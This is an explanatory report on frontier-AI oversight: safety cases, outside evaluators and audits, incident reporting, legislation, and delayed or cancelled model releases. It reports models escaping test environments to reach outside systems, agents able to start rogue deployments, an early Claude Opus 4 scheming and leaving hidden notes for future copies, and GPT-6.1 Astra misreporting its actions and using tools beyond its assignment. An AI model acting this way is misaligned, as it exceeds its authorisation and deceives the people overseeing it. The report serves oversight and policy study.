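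A safety case can also cover just one use of a model. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. They considered the danger that the agent might leak the company's secrets and the measures that could prevent it. A lab could write a similar case for offering a model to vetted biologists, and another for offering it to the public with stricter filters. Each case would apply only if the lab could restrict the model to that use. Anthropic already separates users this way by selling the same model as Fable and Mythos.

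The lack of a failure history is a more serious objection. Reactor engineers can use decades of records on pumps and valves, but an AI lab has no comparable record of how often a new model's safeguards fail. People also look for ways to defeat those safeguards, so a failure rate the lab measures this month may be wrong next month. Copying the nuclear industry's calculations to give a precise annual probability of an AI catastrophe would therefore be misleading.

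Analysts can use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) without failure rates. They start with the harm they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of the people and software that control the system and the information each receives. For every command, they ask what would happen if the person or software responsible didn't give it, or gave it wrongly, at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. They then work out what could cause each mistake.

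*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to the UK institute's scenario. One failure in the analysis was that staff might shut the agent down too late after it tried to send out data. Staff can respond in time only if they know about the problem, and a diagram of who receives which warnings can reveal gaps. OpenAI's late discovery of the Hugging Face breach exposed such a gap.

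Mylius concluded that STPA could find causes that less structured methods might miss. The demonstration was on paper, followed a few of the possible failures within one of 18 hazards, and did not test whether using the method would make a frontier lab safer. Mylius also cites some practical evidence from conventional software. In a Google pilot, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Kierans and colleagues cite research showing that STPA and a related method can expose hazards in machine learning, but need continuous monitoring after release to remain workable.

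Models also change much faster than the products that regulators usually license. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after it published the system card for version 5.1. A standard FDA review takes about ten months, and a lab might replace a model several times during a review that long. Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology had the same problem, even though no regulator was involved.

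A manufacturer that modifies a certified aircraft can often reuse evidence for the unchanged parts. AI labs would find this harder, because retraining can affect a model's behaviour in unexpected places. But they could reuse evidence about stable parts of the system, such as access controls and shutdown procedures, and repeat the tests that depend on the model itself. They could also start writing the safety case before training the model, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, to leave less work for the end.

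OpenAI has moved some way towards this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that labs should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Starting with training is sensible, since a model can do harm before release, but a company can easily produce a long document that nobody has the power to reject. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues warn that it could happen with AI safety cases.

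Anthropic says in its own policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Until such bodies exist, it asks outside reviewers to publish comments on some of its Risk Reports, but has not given them the power to block a release.

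## Outside testing, audits and incident reports

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the lab that tests its models or examines its safety work. Several have worked with frontier labs for years, and in autumn 2026 one of them moved some of its staff into Anthropic's offices. None of them can block a model's launch, so their influence depends on how much a lab shows them and how much they may publish.

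### The evaluators and their access

METR measures what AI agents can do on a computer and, more recently, has studied whether they might take actions nobody intended. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive the people in charge of them, and in 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, helped write the virology test that OpenAI gave Astra.

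The UK and US governments also test models. Each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June of that year. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) refers to a federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This is probably the American agency under a third name, because on 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

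Outside testers' access before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. With more time, they can design tests for a particular model and rerun any that went wrong. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* considers doing most of the testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the one the lab will release. That would give testers more time, but the institute says there is no agreed definition of a close enough resemblance. The institute also wants labs to guarantee that they will not log its tests, since a lab that kept the questions could train its next model on them.

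UK AISI also suggests retesting a model after launch when its developer connects it to new tools, such as web search, or when outside research gives users new ways to improve its performance.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. A model may recognise that it is being tested without revealing this in its answers.

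In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR unusually deep access, sharing their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the labs' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make one that would survive serious efforts to stop it, but expected this to become more plausible within months.

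METR had needed companies' approval for certain earlier reports. The four labs in the pilot had no right to approve its public report, though they could redact private information about themselves. A lab could also leave the pilot unannounced until it approved the use of that information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out.

METR acknowledges that, to keep good relations with the labs, it seldom contested redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that they are wrong, but the report doesn't identify which of the four labs has the weakest controls.

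### Who pays the evaluators

METR accepts no money from AI companies or donations from frontier lab employees. Its funding comes mainly from grants and gifts from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. But it makes heavy use of the labs' models through free access that would otherwise be expensive.

Apollo Research takes the opposite view and generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates.

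Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, but unconditional donations from employees of Anthropic (32%) and OpenAI (6%) made up 38% of its 2025 revenue, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The policy follows AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators that requires members to publish their conflict-of-interest rules.

Each of these evaluators depends on the labs. A paid evaluator has a reason to keep its client, and even an unpaid one can lose its access. Few organisations can do this work, according to the Frontier Model Forum, which gives evaluators some bargaining power, but only with labs that want an outside assessment.

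### Four levels of assurance

An outside test can mean a few days spent testing a chatbot or months working inside a company, and a lab may describe both as independent evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, wrote the paper with dozens of others, including staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work if labs followed the paper's advice.

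| Level | What distinguishes it | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
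| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

To reach the top level, auditors would need to know, for example, that the model they tested was the one in use and that the company had not hidden a more dangerous one. Proving that nothing has been hidden is much harder than checking the company's answers.

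Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers, penetration testers and product-testing laboratories. They borrow several rules from such fields. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an auditing firm and a lab, and companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would inspect the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed.

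Enron's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the company's misleading accounts. In 2000 the firm earned more from other work for Enron than from the audit. Congress later barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would raise questions about Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator, because Accenture is a consulting company that also earns money by helping businesses use AI, including Claude.

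UL, a product-testing laboratory that certifies electrical goods, keeps inspecting factories after testing a sample because later units may differ from it. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a change to the model or its software undermines them.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road. An AI model could also learn to recognise tests and behave better during them, even if nobody at the lab intended it, which is a good argument for auditors to study ordinary use as well.

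### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

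Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says this access lets embedded evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and question staff. They can check whether the company keeps its promises, and report incidents. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, or decided how to fund them.

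METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can first require METR to remove some sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

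METR's record suggests that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI doing research by itself. METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic planned to revise the report.

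METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that the risk was low. But METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic said in its securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. The timing alone does not show that METR's review influenced the statement.

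Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Financial auditors with comparable personal ties might have to step aside.

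Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors can demand records and order a bank to change its conduct. METR's critical reviews are evidence that it won't simply approve whatever Anthropic does, but unlike the bank supervisors, it can only advise and publish.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" AI labs is premature. She says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that labs seldom make claims precise enough to verify. AI evaluators often have to rely on judgement where financial auditors can apply accounting rules, so other experts need to see the evidence, and Anthropic's redactions prevented that.

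Even so, the arrangement goes beyond what Brundage and colleagues described in January as the peak of practice. The breadth of access looks closer to AAL-2, at least at one company.

### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to take similar steps. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

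- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The plan resembles the way banks divide responsibility for risk, and it would bring problems to directors who might otherwise hear only from management. But it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The six signatories do not include Microsoft or the Chinese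 labs.

### How aviation learns from accidents

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but airlines had no regular way to pass such warnings to one another.

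The FAA responded with a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons. Someone who reports within ten days generally escapes an FAA fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

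The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American aviation accidents. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA, so that it could criticise the regulator as well as the airline. Its investigators can take control of the wreckage and flight recorders. The board publishes its findings on the cause and recommends changes. It can't impose them, but the department has to reply. Courts may not use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which helps keep the investigation separate from disputes over compensation.

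### The break-ins of 2026

Frontier labs had several similar accidents in 2026. In each case below, an AI developer disclosed that a model being tested had reached a system outside the company.

| Developer | What its models reached | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July |
| Anthropic | Other organisations' systems, in four cases | First disclosure by early August, another in September |
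| Meta | Another organisation's system | Early August |
| OpenAI | Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | By the end of September |

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, other labs learned that a model could get out of a test environment and cause damage. In this respect, they were better informed than the airlines of 1974. Labs have a commercial reason to hide such failures, so the companies that published them deserve some credit.

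But in every case the public relied on the developer to discover the incident, decide that it was serious and describe it accurately. OpenAI chose its own outside investigators after the Hugging Face breach, and it could have decided not to use any. No AI investigator has the safety board's legal power to secure a company's evidence, so a lab that wanted to conceal an accident could refuse to cooperate.

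Frontier labs also lack a counterpart to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which helps airlines learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. An engineer at a lab may similarly notice that a model almost escaped its test environment. If the engineer can report this only to managers or to a regulator that might fine the company, other labs may never hear of it. Limited immunity for people who report mistakes can protect careless people, but aviation reduces that risk by excluding deliberate violations and accidents.

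In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The fine is up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but these developers must disclose to what extent they used third-party evaluators.

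The law defines a critical incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as do some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The breach at Hugging Face, which caused no reported injuries, would probably not have qualified, although an aviation regulator would want to hear about a near miss of this kind. From 2027 the state will publish anonymous annual summaries of the reports it receives, which should help other labs learn from them.

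New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

**Illinois.** SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and has similar transparency rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, so until then labs in all three states can choose whether to commission one.

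**European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it promise to file a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable.

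The code is voluntary and Meta declined to sign it, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a very large company, that is a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

### Whether anyone can block a release

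None of the three state laws requires a lab to get approval before releasing a model. The EU doesn't require it either, but the Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk. That power is closer to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft already in service than to its power to refuse a certificate.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the US government should have both kinds of power. He had favoured transparency laws because the dangers were too uncertain to regulate precisely. He said the dangers had become clearer when Claude Mythos Preview proved that AI posed real risks to cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow.

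He proposed compulsory testing by a qualified third party for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. A government agency could do the testing itself, or authorise private organisations to do it and inspect their work. If the results showed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, the government could block the model or reverse its release. Developers would also have to report incidents in these areas promptly.

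In November he went further and suggested that the federal centre for AI standards could decide when labs should pause training, according to Johnson. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but does not think lawsuits alone are enough. Courts usually act after someone is harmed, which is too late for a catastrophe.

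Amodei's June essay also sets out some objections to regulation. Officials often know less than companies about complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. Delay also harms people, as the debate over the 1962 drug law made clear. In the same essay, Amodei complains that new drugs spend seven or eight years in the regulatory process, and fears that the system won't cope with the discoveries AI will bring. Critics can fairly ask why an AI regulator would be any quicker.

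A president could use the power to punish a company for political reasons or to help a friendly one. Amodei proposes limiting the power to four risks and adding protections against favouritism, but those protections would have to restrain the officials who held the power. Opponents also suspect Anthropic's motives, because a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a new competitor. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to shape regulation in its favour. The computing-power threshold would spare most small developers but still burden a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

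The Trump administration prefers self-policing. The signatories of its accord accept that turning their promises into law may eventually make sense. But in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes the day's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

Cotra's point about immature methods may be the hardest to answer. If experts can't agree on how to measure the danger, a regulator might block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. This problem is serious for loss of control but less so for cyberattacks, because breaking into a well-protected system is direct evidence of what a model can do. A government could therefore begin with the power to block models over cyber risks and extend it to other dangers as the tests improve.

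## Releases that were delayed, limited or cancelled

No regulator has to approve a frontier model before launch, so labs decide when to hold one back. They have done so several times since 2019. OpenAI released one model in stages over nine months and cancelled another a few weeks before its planned launch. Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from the companies, which have more reason to publicise cautious decisions than hasty ones.

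### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 could continue an opening passage for a page or more. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects. It also sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

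In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. It published only a much smaller version. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could build their own copy, but hoped to limit how many did so and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

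In May, OpenAI began to describe its approach as staged release, which means releasing a model in steps, with time between them to watch for harm. OpenAI released progressively larger versions, with size measured in parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | Who had the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI |
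| May | 355 million | OpenAI and selected partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI and partners, including four research organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Everyone |

Before each step, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from the next version, whether anyone was misusing the current one, and how soon others would build something similar. It also asked outsiders to investigate. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The 72% figure overstates what the model could do alone, because a person had picked some of the better samples, as a propagandist might.

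Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four extremist ideologies and showed that it could then write propaganda for each of them. Others worked on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI estimated in August that a useful detector would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but its own detector for the full model was right about 95% of the time.

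That gap matters a lot when most text is genuine. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 95 of the machine-written articles but also wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about five out of six flagged articles would be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, followed OpenAI's example and held back their larger models.

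OpenAI released the full model in November. Cornell's readers had given its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public, so OpenAI concluded that releasing it would add little danger. OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Other developers had by then released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing the staged release partly to set an example for the field.

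OpenAI used the nine-month delay to study GPT-2 and published a detector and a model card based on the template by Mitchell and colleagues. It did not make the model itself safer. The delay cost OpenAI little revenue because GPT-2 was a research project and the company had no product built on it.

### The first Claude and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months. The technology was so new that the company was unsure how safe it was, and it did not want to start a race. OpenAI then started one by launching ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei said that Anthropic had arguably had the opportunity to "seize the ChatGPT moment", and that waiting had real commercial consequences. Claude became publicly available in March 2023.

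Amodei, the chief executive, was recalling this more than two years later, in reply to a question about whether the company's mission was just marketing. He described general uncertainty about a new kind of product and did not cite any test that Claude had failed. Such uncertainty is a reasonable cause for delay, but outsiders cannot check it.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months on safety before launching it on 14 March 2023. Outside experts got harmful answers from early versions, and OpenAI used their findings to train the model and improve its filters. By OpenAI's own measurements, the launch version was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for forbidden content.

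OpenAI also asked the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The testers found early versions ineffective at this, but they did not have access to the final version.

The GPT-4 system card also reports that OpenAI asked forecasters how different launch plans might affect the race between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, but OpenAI did not wait that long. Some of the public had been using GPT-4 since February, when Microsoft built it into Bing Chat, so safety work ended later for OpenAI's own product than for Microsoft's.

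### Claude Opus 4, 2025

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing it, even for use inside the company.

Apollo gave the model a strong goal and put it in situations where deception would help achieve that goal. In some of these tests, the model tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. The situations were artificial and the attempts would probably not have worked, but Apollo found that this version schemed more readily than the other models it had studied.

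Anthropic continued training the model. It found that early versions were too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set up the conversation, and it believed that much of what Apollo saw had the same cause. Later versions behaved much better in Anthropic's own tests, and the company released one on 22 May 2025. Apollo's advice was not binding and did not apply directly to the released version, but Apollo, an outside evaluator, had seen the model early enough for its warning to be useful.

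Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, for reasons unrelated to Apollo's findings. Its policy at the time sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on those laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. In the interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said a model at the third level could guide an unskilled person through work that would otherwise require, for instance, a PhD in virology. Without safeguards, he said, the number of people able to do such work could rise from tens of thousands to tens of millions. He thought Anthropic might reach that level within the year.

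Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 did not settle whether the model had reached the third level of the company's safety policy. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. Participants with ordinary internet access averaged 25%, while those who also had the model without its safeguards averaged 63%. A better plan is still far from a working weapon, but the improvement was large enough that Anthropic could not rule out the third level, so it applied that level's protections as a precaution. It added filters for dangerous conversations and more than 100 security controls, some of which limit how fast data can leave its servers, so that a thief would need longer to copy the model's weights.

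These protections do not appear to have delayed Anthropic much, but they have made its models less attractive to some customers. Amodei has said that biologists joke about how strict the biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes cite this strictness to sell their own models, according to Constantin's *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (2026).

### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

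Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but, because of their skill at hacking, did not make one generally available until June. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Such a model could help criminals break into software as well as help defenders repair it.

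In April Anthropic gave access to a group of partners under Project Glasswing. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

Anthropic widened access on 9 June, when it released a newer model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations as Claude Mythos 5. This gave the public most of the model's abilities. Fable 5 scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, compared with 45.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

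Three days after the launch, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered restrictions on access to the model. This is a rare case in which someone outside the lab limited a release, though the public already had the model. The restrictions did not keep the model line off the market for long, and by September Anthropic had published the system card for Fable 5.1, another model for general use.

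Amodei wrote in October that by waiting, Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The wait was one of nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's approach to AI legislation, so he had good reason to choose flattering examples. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not.

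The delay gave defenders a head start of about six months at most. The partners received Mythos in April, and in October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Six months is enough time to repair many important programs, if the people who run them install the updates.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at every stage, so it could not take a version back once people had downloaded it or see what they did with it. Anthropic kept Mythos's weights and provided the model as a service, so it could monitor use and cut off a customer. This made each stage easier to reverse, and Anthropic could learn more from it if it watched closely.

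At each stage of a release, a lab still learns only about the people it has included. Software companies looking for their own bugs can show how useful a model is for defence, but they have little reason to look for ways around the safeguards that the public version will depend on. Amodei acknowledged this limit in his interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". Staged release can postpone wide deployment and make it less dangerous, but a lab that eventually sells to everyone still cannot fully know what its model can do until then.

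### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reported that the model was supposed to carry out more complex tasks with less human help than GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal revealed the cancellation on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

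Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). She named two evaluations on which it had done worse than its predecessor, one testing whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other whether it reported its own actions truthfully (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

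Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model sometimes misled people about what it had or had not done during a task, and that it used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission. Each fault makes the other worse, because a user can often undo an unwanted action, such as a message sent to the wrong person, but only after learning about it.

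These results concerned the model's behaviour, whereas the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mainly concern dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The tests also compared two successive models, and imperfect tests are most trustworthy in comparisons of that kind. OpenAI had already measured similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. That model's system card has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users, including a test of what the model tells people when its search tool is broken.

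The final decision formally belonged to the chief executive or his delegate. Jain's explanation shows that safety staff supplied the evidence, but not whether they had to argue for the cancellation.

OpenAI planned to investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and use the same base model for further research, according to *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short summary of the Journal's report. A base model is the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, before a lab shapes how the model behaves. By keeping it, OpenAI could preserve much of its investment and try to correct the faults later with different training.

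This also means a version of the technology remained in use inside the company, where monitoring had failed to prevent the Hugging Face breach two months earlier. According to Ray, Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

OpenAI gave up the October launch of GPT-6.1 and the chance to present the model at its developer conference on 29 September. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that it had released the week before. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next Astra model, appeared on 17 November. Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra than originally planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have gone on sale.

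### Anthropic's pauses, August to November 2026

Anthropic had already paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, in response to two incidents that became public in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that nobody had authorised. The models in these incidents were running without their normal cybersecurity safeguards as part of a test, and in one case an outside evaluator's test environment had mistakenly allowed internet access. Anthropic moved some teams to security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its previous work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

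Anthropic disclosed this pause only around the start of September. In mid-August it had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two statements may refer to different models or risks, but someone who read only the earlier one could easily have thought work was continuing as normal.

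On 30 November Amodei announced several further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. News reports sometimes treated them as a single pause, but they affect different stages of a model's life:

- **General release.** Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models to the public until it improves its misuse classifiers. Amodei said they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This pushed back some launches.
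- **Internal deployment.** The company delayed full internal use of one frontier model. Staff could use it only in limited ways while Anthropic continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- **Pretraining.** Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect model weights better and improve its alignment work.
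- **Research use.** As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

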